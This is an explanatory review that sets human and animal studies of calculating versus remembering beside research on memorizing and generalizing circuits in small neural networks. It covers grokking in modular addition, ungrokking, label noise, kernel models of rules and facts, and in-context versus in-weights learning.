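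Rickard then gave the pound arithmetic participants new problems. They mostly went back to the algorithm, taking about 8 seconds at first, compared with 13 seconds at the start of training. They made errors on 28% of the new problems, compared with 2.4% of practiced ones. Reversing a practiced problem caused nearly as many errors, with people who had learned 4 # 17 = 31 making errors on 25% of problems such as 4 # __ = 31. Their speed and accuracy on practiced problems had depended on a memory that worked in only one direction.

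Mixing in the new problems also affected how participants solved the practiced ones. They had reported using the algorithm on less than 1% of trials in the last practice session, but during the test they reported using it on about 10% of the practiced problems. Even when they remembered the answer, they took about 2 seconds instead of 1.2. Neither theory predicted this, and it suggests that the surrounding problems, as well as the problem itself, influence whether a person calculates or remembers.

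### Looking for both routes on a single trial

If calculating and remembering race to produce an answer, people should be doing both at once on many trials. In 1991, Brian Compton and Gordon Logan asked participants after some alphabet arithmetic problems whether they had counted, remembered, or done both at once. Participants reported counting on 20% of the problems, remembering on 56% and doing both on 24%. The reports of doing both came mainly in the middle of the transition from counting to remembering, and response times on those trials fell between the times for counting alone and remembering alone.

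Rickard points to a follow-up in which Compton and Logan offered eight choices, including one for trying to remember and then counting. Reports of doing both at once dropped to 9%, and about half of the participants never reported it. People may have used "both" in the original experiment for any trial they found hard to describe. Process dissociation avoids asking people to describe their thinking. It compares tasks on which two processes agree with tasks on which they conflict.

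*The temporal dynamics of strategy execution in cognitive skill learning* introduced a task that let experimenters identify a participant's strategy on every trial without asking. The participant saw a number, such as 21, and silently counted up from it, pressing the space bar with each count, until the computer signaled them to stop. They then said the number they had reached, such as 32. Since 21 always led to 32, participants gradually learned the answers. Anyone who said "32" before the stop signal must have remembered it, and the key presses showed how far they had counted first.

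If counting and remembering had raced, people should have completed at least one count on about 86% of the first few memory trials for each number, when remembering was still slow. They did so on about 10%. On the trials leading up to the first correct answer from memory, people took longer and longer to make their first count, with the slowdown peaking at over 800 milliseconds, but they made later counts at their usual pace. Evidently, people tried to remember first and started counting only when they failed or lacked confidence in the result.

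The result was different when participants had to tap the key without counting until the computer displayed the answer. They still paused before the first tap, which is further evidence against a simple race. But once they had started, they often kept tapping at almost normal speed while they finished remembering. Two routes can apparently overlap when only one of them needs to retrieve something from memory. Selection is therefore the better account of mental arithmetic, but it may reflect competition for a shared resource rather than a general rule about how routes interact.

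### A rat's earlier route returns

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, studied a task with a true conflict input. They trained rats in a plus-shaped maze. Each rat always started from the same arm, such as the south, and found food in the same side arm, such as the west. The rat could reach the food either by learning where it was or by learning to turn left.

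To tell the routes apart, Packard and McGaugh occasionally started the rats from the opposite arm. A rat heading for the remembered place would still go west, while one repeating the remembered turn would go left and end up in the east. Shortly before this probe trial, they injected some of the rats with lidocaine to silence either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* explains that this anesthetic temporarily stops a brain region from working.

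| Condition | Usual choice on day 8 | Usual choice on day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither region silenced | remembered place | remembered turn |
| Hippocampus silenced | no preference | remembered turn |
| Caudate nucleus silenced | remembered place | remembered place |

Untreated rats shifted from going to the place to making the turn as their training continued. Silencing the caudate nucleus on day 16 made the rats go to the place again. They had no time to relearn the location between the injection and the probe, so they must have remembered it even while they were making the turn. Silencing the hippocampus on day 8 did not make the rats turn, presumably because they had not yet learned the turn well enough for it to control their behavior.

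The two regions show a double dissociation, and the experimenters knew in advance which choice each route would produce. A race between the routes, a selection of one or a weighting of both could each produce these choices, so the experiment does not show how the rat's brain settles the conflict. Besides the amount of training, visual features of the surroundings and emotional arousal affect which kind of learning dominates.

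### Control by the less uncertain system

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation for such shifts. In their account, an animal has two systems for estimating how good an action is. A planning system uses knowledge of what leads to what to follow an action's likely consequences step by step. A caching system stores a running estimate of how well each action has turned out, without recording why. Each system also tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and the system with the less uncertain estimates controls the choice.

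Early in training, the planning system's estimates are usually more certain because it makes better use of limited experience. If an animal learns that a corridor leads to a room and that the room contains food, it can immediately infer that the corridor is worth entering. The caching system learns more slowly because information about the food spreads back to earlier actions only over repeated trials. With long practice, its estimates become precise. Planning still involves some error each time, because the animal has to follow a chain of consequences and may have to cut the search short, so control passes to the cached values.

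Daw and colleagues wanted to explain experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food and the experimenters then made the food unpleasant, for instance by pairing it with illness. When they next had access to the lever, moderately trained rats pressed less, even though pressing no longer delivered food, but rats with much more training often kept pressing. In the theory, the planning system uses the food's new value at once, while the cached value of pressing stays high until the rat presses and gets a worse result.

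The theory also explains why extra training doesn't always produce a habit. Rats remain sensitive to the food's value for longer when the action is close to the reward, such as putting their heads into the food tray. Planning such an action takes few steps, so little error accumulates. Rats also tend to remain sensitive when they have learned two actions that produce two different foods. These exceptions are good evidence for the theory because an account in which practice alone creates habits would not predict them.

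The brain could also average the two systems' estimates, weighting each by its certainty, instead of giving complete control to the less uncertain system. If the estimates are independent and unbiased, the best weights are proportional to one divided by the variance, which statisticians use to measure uncertainty. Suppose the food has become worthless, so the planning system values the lever at 0 while the cached value is still 10. The average would fall between the two, closer to the more certain estimate.

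| Stage of training | Variance of planned value | Variance of cached value | Value if the more certain system decides | Value if both count by certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Late | 1 | 0.25 | 10 | 8 |

Under either arrangement, the wrong value has most of the influence late in training. The caching system's certainty comes from experience with the food when it was still good, and making the food unpleasant does not raise that system's uncertainty before the rat presses the lever again. A route can gain control by being reliable on familiar inputs and keep it on a new input where it is wrong.

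Experiments can distinguish the three principles by changing one property of a route at a time. If the routes race, slowing the algorithm should give memory more control even if the algorithm stays as accurate. In Rickard's theory, the slowdown should have this effect only if it affects the first step. If control depends on reliability, making one route less accurate should reduce its influence even if its speed stays the same.

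Some of these principles apply to artificial networks better than others. An ordinary transformer runs every layer before it gives an answer, so a route can't determine the answer by finishing early. Its routes add to the logits, which is closer to weighting, but a more reliable route doesn't necessarily contribute more.

### Did people learn a rule or examples?

People's answers to inputs outside the range they practiced can show what they learned. In a 1997 study by Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel, participants learned with feedback to predict one quantity from another over a limited range of values, then made predictions for values beyond that range.

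Suppose the practiced pairs follow the rule y = 2x for x from 30 to 70. When x is 90, someone applying the rule should answer 180. Someone who can only repeat the answer to the most similar example should say about 140, the answer for 70. DeLosh and colleagues found that people extended the trend beyond the practiced answers. On curved functions, however, they tended to depart from the true curve, as if continuing in a straighter line.

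One model of how people extrapolate stores only examples during training. When a new input arrives, it retrieves the answers to nearby examples and extends a straight line through them. Like people, it gives nearly correct answers when the rule is a straight line and increasingly wrong ones when the rule is a steep curve. Successful extrapolation therefore doesn't prove that someone learned the rule during practice, because they may have stored examples and applied a simple procedure to them when asked. The pattern of errors on curved functions is better evidence of which they did than success on straight ones.

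In 1998, Michael Erickson and John Kruschke taught people to classify rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a line inside them. A rule about one of these features gave the right category for most rectangles, but a few exceptions belonged to categories of their own. Participants learned both the rule and the exceptions. Erickson and Kruschke then showed them new rectangles outside the practiced range, including some whose closest match in training was an exception. Someone relying on similarity to remembered examples should often have put these in the exception's category, but people usually followed the rule.

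To explain this, Erickson and Kruschke built a model with a rule module, an example module and a gate that learns how much to rely on each. The gate gives the example module more weight for inputs very similar to a known exception and the rule module more weight for other inputs. This is a form of weighting by reliability with weights that depend on the input, so neither module has control for all inputs. Researchers have since given neural networks comparable tests of rules against examples.

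Robert Nosofsky and Mark Johansen argued in 2000 that models with only stored examples could account for several results that others had taken as evidence of separate systems, including this kind of extrapolation. The simplest way is to make similarity narrower around the exceptions, so that a new rectangle gets an exception's category only if the two are almost identical. People would then seem to follow a rule on new rectangles because the many regular examples outweigh the exception. The participants' choices rule out a simple stored-example model that uses the same breadth of similarity for every example, but they don't show that people had a separate mechanism for the rule.

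## Memorizing and generalizing circuits in small networks

Psychologists have to infer from a person's answers whether that person learned a rule or memorized examples. Researchers who train a small network can also inspect its weights, and for one simple task they have worked out in detail how a network comes to follow the rule.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They used a modulus of 113, so the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, and 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training problem right but did badly on the test problems. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training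 data. Alethea Power and colleagues had discovered this kind of delay in 2021 and named it grokking.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by rotation. A person could add 100 and 50 on a clock face with 113 positions by turning the hand 100 steps, then 50 more, and reading off where it points. The network uses several such clocks at once. On each clock, one step turns the hand by a different angle, w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The main network's five "key frequencies" were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

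For each key frequency, the calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of values, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the total angle, using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights turn the result into a score for every possible answer c, equal to cos(w(a+b−c)).

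The network then adds up the scores from the different frequencies. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, the highest possible score. A single frequency would not be enough, because wrong answers can score almost as high. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer gets 5 points and this wrong one gets about 1.4.

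Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by ablation. The loss increased a lot when they removed any one of the key frequencies from the logits. It fell by 70% when they kept only the key frequencies, so what remained of the network's other activity still slightly hurt performance at the end of training.

### Following both circuits through training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could measure the two circuits separately at earlier stages of training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the logits, which measures how well the generalizing circuit performs alone. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and tested the network on its training problems. Memorized answers follow no regular pattern, so they should be spread over all the frequencies and survive the removal of a few. The excluded loss therefore measures how well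 the network could do from memory.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | begins to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network still answered the training problems just as well but relied less and less on memorization. The generalizing circuit contributed for thousands of epochs before it controlled the answers to new problems. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, attribute the delay to noise from the memorized solution, which interferes with the generalizing circuit's answers until cleanup. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process in two-layer networks, where weight decay prunes the frequencies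 that the final solution does not use.

These measurements require knowing which frequencies the network ends up using, so researchers can make them only in retrospect. Nanda and colleagues therefore could not use them to predict when test accuracy would rise. The measurements also separate the two circuits imperfectly. Varma and colleagues, who split the logits in a similar way, warn that both circuits favor the right answer on training problems. Some of the memorizing circuit's output can therefore look like the generalizing circuit's and make the generalizing circuit seem stronger than it is.

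### Why the generalizing circuit takes over

After a network reaches perfect training accuracy, its prediction loss continues to fall as the right answer's logit rises further above the others. With two possible answers, a gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.127 and a gap of 4 gives 0.018. Training therefore keeps increasing the logits, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights, and they argue that this balance favors the more efficient circuit.

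In their weighted-sum simulation of a generalizing circuit (G) and a memorizing circuit (M), the two outputs are identical on training examples, so the prediction loss depends only on w_G + w_M. Weight decay does distinguish between them, because it charges for the size of the network weights that each circuit needs:

penalty = (α/2) × [(w_G^(1/κ) × P_G)² + (w_M^(1/κ) × P_M)²]

Here P_G and P_M are the sizes the circuits need to produce one unit of output, and α is the strength of weight decay. The exponent arises because each layer multiplies the output of the layer before it. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2^κ, so scaling the output by w requires scaling the weights by only w^(1/κ).

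At the cheapest split, moving a little of the output from one circuit to the other must leave the penalty unchanged. When κ is less than 2, this condition gives

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ))

When κ is 2 or more, the solution with the lowest weight penalty uses only the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues set κ to 1.2 in their simulation, which makes the exponent 3. If the memorizing circuit needs weights twice as large as the generalizing circuit's, its share is then one-eighth as large.

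| P_M, when P_G is 1 | Generalizing circuit's share of the output | Answer to a new problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/9 | the memorizing circuit's, which is wrong |
| 1 | 1/2 | a tie |
| 2 | 8/9 | the generalizing circuit's, which is right |

In this simulation, the memorizing circuit gives confident wrong answers to new problems, which makes them conflict inputs. The circuit with the larger share determines the network's answer.

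The memorizing circuit must store one more answer for each additional training example, so P_M grows with the dataset. P_G stays the same because the generalizing circuit already gives the right answer to new examples. The memorizing circuit is more efficient until the dataset reaches a critical size, where the two circuits are equally efficient. Beyond that size, the generalizing circuit is more efficient. The strength of weight decay, α, does not appear in the ratio, so it should affect how quickly the network changes but not the critical size.

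The generalizing circuit wins because it is more efficient, and it wins late because it is also slower to learn. When the simulated circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss. When the generalizing circuit was both slower and less efficient, test loss never fell. The outcome can also depend on which mechanism forms first, a possibility researchers have studied in networks that can either store an answer or find it in the prompt.

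### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. To measure how large the weights must be for memorizing, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. For generalizing, they used networks trained on large datasets, in which the rotation method accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. As the number of examples grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but the generalizing networks did not. However, networks with different random starting weights varied a lot, and the most efficient memorizing networks could need smaller weights than the generalizing ones.

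The theory also led the researchers to predict an effect nobody had reported, which they called ungrokking. If a network that has already learned to generalize is trained further on a dataset smaller than the critical size, it should go back to memorizing. To test this, they trained networks on all 12,769 problems, then continued training on small subsets. With a small enough subset, training accuracy stayed perfect while accuracy on the other problems fell almost to zero. The transition was sharp, and it came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay. Several other arithmetic and algebraic tasks gave similar results.

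This is the best evidence for the theory. Removing examples was enough to change which circuit controlled the network's output. Networks often forget an old task when they learn a new one, but these networks saw no new examples or answers.

Near the critical size, the circuits should be about equally strong. Depending on κ, either one circuit would take over completely or the network would settle on a mixture of the two. A mixture should produce semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly showed semi-grokking. One of these ended with a test accuracy of 83%. According to the theory, it had learned a fully general rule that a competing circuit sometimes overrode, though someone who saw only the score might conclude that it had learned an approximate rule.

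Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed for either outcome and few runs showed semi-grokking clearly. Many others stayed at middling accuracy only for a time. One network trained on 1,532 examples stayed near 55% accuracy for about 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%, perhaps because it had learned a more efficient version of the generalizing circuit.

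The critical size also depended on the network's history. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached a test accuracy of roughly 70%. Networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. Two networks with the same design and current training data can therefore be governed by different circuits because of what they learned earlier.

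### Other explanations of grokking

There is also evidence for two circuits in networks trained on sparse parity. In this task, the network receives a string of bits and must determine whether a few particular positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. It has to discover which positions matter. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) describes grokking on this task as a competition between a sparse subnetwork and a dense one. The sparse subnetwork produces the logits that generalize, and it grows during grokking. Researchers disagree about whether competing subnetworks also explain how the language model BERT generalizes.

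Other explanations of grokking give efficiency no role. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) reviews several. On one account, a network that has memorized its training data drifts at random among solutions that fit the data equally well until it reaches one that generalizes. Boaz Barak and colleagues found evidence against this in sparse parity. No starting weights were especially lucky, and running several copies of a network did not produce a solution sooner. They also found a hidden measure of progress that improved continuously, as the restricted loss does in modular addition.

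Another explanation of grokking is that solutions with a certain overall weight size tend to generalize, and that weight decay slowly shrinks the network to that size. But Satvik Golechha observed grokking even when training rewarded large weights. This also challenges the efficiency theory, because rewarding large weights should not favor the circuit that needs smaller ones.

Vimal Thilak and colleagues found that the last layer's weights sometimes alternate between leveling off and growing rapidly. Each burst of growth causes a spike in the loss and moves the network to a different region of possible solutions, often with a sudden improvement in test accuracy. They called this the slingshot mechanism. It disappears with weight decay, so it can't explain grokking in the runs where weight decay matters most. Most of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained also grokked without it.

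Grokking can also occur in a simple linear model. Noam Levi and colleagues conclude that the delay there occurs mainly because the test loss converges more slowly than the training loss. A late rise in test accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a network has two circuits. In modular addition, the evidence for two circuits comes from separate measurements of each and from the successful prediction of ungrokking.

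Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it takes longer. Varma and colleagues therefore accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that the training method itself may weakly favor efficient circuits.

### A rule hidden by false labels

In ordinary grokking, memorized answers and calculated answers agree on every training problem. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, made them disagree by giving some training problems false answers. On these conflict inputs, a network gives the true sum if it follows the rule and the false training answer if it relies on memory.

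Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on half of the problems in addition modulo 113, replacing up to 80% of the answers with random wrong ones. At 80%, the training set contained about 1,300 true answers and 5,100 false ones. The networks had from 17 to 4,097 hidden units, and most trained for 200,000 epochs. The tests used only true answers.

Networks too small to store all the false answers often gave the true sum even for problems with false labels. Larger networks reproduced every label, true or false, so the stored answers determined their output on the falsely labeled problems. With stronger weight decay, a network had to be larger to do this. Once a network was large enough to fit all the labels, increasing its size further generally improved its accuracy on new problems.

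When most of the labels were false, however, the usual (ReLU) networks did poorly on new problems. They might never have learned to add, or memorized answers might have outweighed the output of the rule they had learned. To find out which, Liu and Lu used a method called frequency filtration. Each neuron has one set of weights for a, another for b and a third for the possible answers. They broke the third set down into waves of different frequencies, found the strongest frequency, and kept only that frequency in all three sets, without further training.

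The filtered networks could reach near-perfect accuracy on new problems even when 80% of the training labels were false. A second network, built from the frequencies the filter discarded, still reproduced many of the false answers but performed poorly on new problems. The original network had evidently learned the rule, although its answers gave little sign of it.

The filter uses the known solution to modular addition, so it could have supplied the rule rather than extracted it from the network. It chooses a single frequency for each neuron but does not set the phase, which is where the wave peaks. For a network to add correctly, the phases of the weights for a and b must sum to the phase of the weights for the answer. The trained networks approximately satisfied this condition, though less closely when more of the labels were false. In networks trained on subtraction, the phase for the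 answer matched the difference instead. The filter would not create these relationships, so they must have come from training.

After training, Liu and Lu also changed the function that each neuron applies to its input. The original function, ReLU, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. When they replaced it with squaring or a mirror image of ReLU, accuracy on new problems stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the false labels fell. The memorized answers depended more on the exact function than the rule did.

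They then tried a simpler filter on a transformer trained with false labels, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer.

| | Training problems with true labels | Training problems with false labels | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
| Filtered transformer | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

The figures give the percentage of answers that matched the label. Performance on new problems improved, but much less than in the best two-layer results, and the filtered transformer still reproduced over a third of the false labels.

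### Sorting neurons into two groups

Most methods for finding circuits remove whole neurons or attention heads. Liu and Lu tested whether this approach could separate the rule from the memorized answers. They ranked the neurons in two ways, by how closely their output weights followed a single wave and by the largest effect they could have on the output. Only the first ranking uses knowledge of the rotation method. They then took as many neurons from the top of each ranking as gave the best accuracy on held-out problems, and the smallest group from the bottom that could reproduce the false labels to a set standard.

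In wide networks, these two groups had no neurons in common. This suggests separate mechanisms, but neurons outside the top group must also have carried part of the rule. The top group alone was only somewhat more accurate on new problems than the whole network, with the clearest gains when few labels were false. Filtering the whole network worked far better than using the top group alone, and also better than filtering the top group.

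An experimenter who only removed whole neurons could have found two separate groups and still badly underestimated how well the network had learned to add, because the rule and the memorized answers used different frequencies within many of the same neurons. Ablation can miss a mechanism if the parts it removes don't match how the network separates its mechanisms.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

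Many tasks have real exceptions that a network ought to remember, such as irregular past tenses. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyze when a learner can both learn a rule and memorize exceptions to it. Each input is a long list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most inputs, the label is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the numbers, which is the rule. For a fraction ε of the training inputs, called facts, a coin flip determines the label. The learner must apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce the label of every fact, without knowing which training inputs are facts.

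A linear model, which can only compute a weighted sum, can't both recover the rule and memorize the facts well. If it recovered the rule perfectly, it would get about half the facts wrong, since a random label agrees with the rule half the time.

Farné and colleagues then consider kernel regression, which predicts a label by comparing the new input with every training example. It is equivalent to a very wide two-layer network in which only the output weights are trained. A simple measure of similarity that illustrates their results is

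K = μ₁² × ρ + μ⋆² × ρ²

where ρ is 1 if the two inputs are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two random lists of 10,000 numbers, ρ is typically about 0.01 in size, and ρ² is about 0.0001. The first term combines weak evidence from many examples, which is what the learner needs to find the rule. The second is almost zero unless the learner meets one of its training inputs again, so it can store a fact with hardly any effect on other predictions. Nosofsky and Johansen's proposal that people use narrower similarity around exceptions works in much the same way.

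The analysis uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for calculating the typical behavior of very large random systems. As long as μ⋆ is greater than zero, the learner can store every fact if the penalty on its weights is small enough. Storing the facts may make it worse at the rule, depending on the balance between the two terms. When the learner minimizes squared error, the best balance is

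(μ⋆/μ₁)² = π / (2(1−ε)²) − 1

This equals 0.94 when 10% of the examples are facts and 1.45 when 20% are, so a larger share of facts requires a larger second term. It does not depend on the number of training examples. With this balance, the learner recalls every fact and is as accurate on new inputs as any of these kernels can be with squared error. If the first term is too large, the learner can reach the same accuracy on new inputs only by forgetting some of the facts. If the second is too large, it recalls the facts but is less accurate on new inputs.

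Within this family, a learner can therefore remember the facts without losing accuracy on new inputs. With 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples for each number in an input, the family's lowest error on new inputs is 20.8%, close to the 20.1% of the best possible method, but the relative gap widens as training data increases. With squared error, 100 times as much data eventually reduces the learner's error by a factor of 10, while the best possible method reduces it by a factor of 100. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the best possible method's rate and also recall the facts.

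They also tried an image task in which the rule was to tell cats from dogs and the facts were 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels. After training a four-layer network, they froze everything except its output weights and refitted those with different penalties. The version that did best on new cats and dogs still gave every car its training label. A two-layer network got some of the car labels wrong at its best setting. This is an easier test than Liu and Lu's, because cars look different from cats and dogs and the rule gives no competing answer for them.

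Like the single-network accounts of reading and past tenses, the kernel model shows that a learner does not need separate parts for rules and exceptions. Every training example can contribute to both terms, and the division between them comes from how the kernel measures similarity. A network that has learned a rule and its exceptions therefore may not have neurons whose removal would destroy one and spare the other.

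### Applying the results to larger networks

The clearest results in modular addition depend on researchers already understanding the network's solution. Researchers need to know the key frequencies to calculate the restricted and excluded losses, and frequency filtration makes sense only because adding by rotation uses waves. Liu and Lu's measure of a neuron's largest possible effect requires no such knowledge and also worked on modular multiplication, but it recovered much less of the addition rule than frequency filtration did. Nobody has an equally precise description of the rules behind most of what a language model does.

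The training conditions were also unusual. Nanda et al. and Varma et al. normally set weight decay to 1, ten times Liu and Lu's default, and trained their networks on the same few thousand examples many thousands of times. These conditions give weight decay a long time to replace one perfect solution with another.

Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in larger networks too, but without the same sharp transitions. They explain grokking by assuming that circuits fall into two distinct groups, one quick to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient, with none in between. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and other tasks, and these vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. Their efficiency is also difficult to compare, because efficiency was originally defined for circuits that do the whole task equally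 well, and none of these circuits gets perfect training accuracy alone.

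## Stored knowledge against learning from the prompt during training

A transformer can answer from associations stored in its weights or from examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt pairs one handwritten letter with the label 7 and another with the label 3, then shows the first letter again. The model can find the matching letter in the prompt and copy its label. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. If that letter also had the label 7 throughout training, the model can instead answer from memory, which is called in-weights learning. A prompt that gives the letter a different label from the one it had in training is called a conflict input.

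In modular addition, long training replaced memorized answers with a general rule. Long training often does the opposite to in-context learning, replacing it with memorized answers, and experiments on small networks show why.

### Four ways to predict a sequence

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, which moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They trained a network on sequences from K random ten-state chains, then tested it on sequences from new chains.

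A network can use either the frequency of single states or the frequency of pairs, meaning how often one state follows another. It can estimate the next state's probability directly from these frequencies, or use them to identify one of the K training chains and recall that chain's probabilities. These choices give four strategies. The two that recall a chain memorize chains rather than sequences, so they also work on new sequences from the training chains, and an ordinary held-out test would not reveal the memorization.

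A smaller example with two states, A and B, shows how the strategies differ. Suppose one training chain stays in its current state 80% of the time, and the other moves to A 90% of the time from either state. A new chain switches states 80% of the time. The table gives the probability that the next state is A after a long sequence ending in A.

| Strategy | First training chain | New chain |
|---|---|---|
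| Single-state generalization: use the overall frequency of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pair generalization: count how often A has followed A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Single-state memorization: identify the chain from the frequencies of A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pair memorization: identify the chain from its transitions | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Correct probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The new chain visits A and B equally often, as the first training chain does, so single-state memorization picks the first chain. Pair memorization picks the second, because frequent switching is very unlikely under the first. Over 100 steps, the sequence is hundreds of thousands of times as probable under the second chain as under the first. Both memorizing strategies therefore assign high probability to a chain that did not generate the sequence. Three of the four strategies make the same predictions on the familiar chain, so only the new chain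 shows which of those three the network is using.

Pair memorization still gives the lowest possible loss on the training chains, because a few states may be enough to identify a familiar chain, whereas estimating all its probabilities by counting takes a longer sequence.

### The circuit for each strategy

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed.

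In single-state generalization, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and the first MLP turns the resulting frequencies into a prediction. The current state has almost no effect. Single-state memorization starts with the same average but combines it with the current state, and the two MLPs use the combination to retrieve stored transition probabilities.

Pair generalization uses an induction head, a circuit that researchers had already found in language models. The first attention layer adds a record of the previous state to each state. If the current state is A, the second layer attends to the earlier positions that came right after an A and averages their contents.

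In pair memorization, the first attention layer also records the previous state, and the first MLP encodes each pair. The second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence into a "task vector" that identifies the chain. The second MLP combines this vector with the current state to predict the next one. When the researchers patched the task vector from one chain's sequence into a run on another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the first chain's probabilities. This is good causal evidence that the vector carries the chain's identity.

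The layout of this last circuit can support generalization as well as memorization. Gibson and colleagues built a stripped-down version and found that it could generalize after training on enough different chains, if the task vector could hold about 100 numbers, one for each transition probability. With few chains, it memorized even when the task vector was that large. A researcher who recognized the layout would still need to test the circuit on new chains to tell whether it generalizes.

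### Two thresholds

Every network began with single-state generalization, and what it did next depended on K, the number of training chains. When K was below about 94, the network moved to single-state memorization and then gradually to pair memorization. When K was higher, it switched abruptly to pair generalization and predicted new chains well. If K was still below a second threshold, which the researchers put at about 7,000, the network eventually moved on to pair memorization and stopped generalizing. Above that threshold, they expect it to keep generalizing however long it trains.

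The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorizing slows down as chains are added. Near the threshold, the outcome varied with the random starting weights. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, all but a few either formed an induction head early or still had none after 50,000 training steps.

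Gibson and colleagues confirmed this explanation by changing how fast each circuit was learned. Slowing the part of training that builds the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain sped up memorization and raised the threshold about tenfold. The first change is especially strong evidence that timing sets the lower threshold, because it left the network's design and capacity unchanged.

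The upper threshold appears to depend on how many chains the network can encode. The researchers did not observe it directly, since a network that is still generalizing might memorize later. They extrapolated it from the time between the start of pair generalization and the switch to pair memorization. This time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², so halving the distance to 7,000 would quadruple it. A separate estimate, based on the fraction of chains that networks memorized, put the limit near 5,000. In the stripped-down circuit, removing one layer from the second MLP lowered the limit by a factor of ten, while changing the first MLP had little effect. The limit therefore seems to come from retrieving a chain's probabilities rather than recognizing the chain.

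### How one circuit slows another

Researchers had disagreed about why networks trained on diverse data generalize. According to the capacity account, they generalize because they run out of room to memorize. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, argued that generalization depends instead on how fast the memorizing and generalizing circuits each learn.

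Their networks learned K random items, each with one of two labels. A prompt contained N labeled items, usually 100, followed by an unlabeled copy of one of them. In a simplified model, an attention head finds the copy and reads its label, an MLP recalls the label from memory, and their logits add up. Early in training, the attention head's two main quantities change at the rates

dw/dt = (c/N) × (e^β − c₂w)

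dβ/dt = (c/N) × w × e^β

Here β measures how sharply the head attends to the matching item, and w measures how strongly the label the head retrieves affects the answer. The factor c is the probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, averaged over the training items. It starts near 0.5 and falls as the MLP memorizes. The number c₂, between 0 and 1, also depends on the MLP.

Both rates are proportional to c, so in-context learning slows down as memorization removes the error that drives it. Suppose that in-context learning would take 1,000 steps if the MLP memorized nothing, and that c falls exponentially, losing 63% of its value every T steps. By step t, in-context learning has made as much progress as it would have made in T × (1 − e^(−t/T)) steps without memorization.

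| T | Most progress possible, in full-speed steps | When in-context learning forms |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | never |
| 1,250 | 1,250 | after about 2,000 steps |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | after about 1,100 steps |

A larger K makes memorization slower and T longer. In-context learning therefore appears only above a threshold number of items, and then it usually doesn't take very long. The time it takes also depends exponentially on the starting value of β, so small random differences can decide the outcome near the threshold. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near this threshold and found the predicted split between early in-context learning and none.

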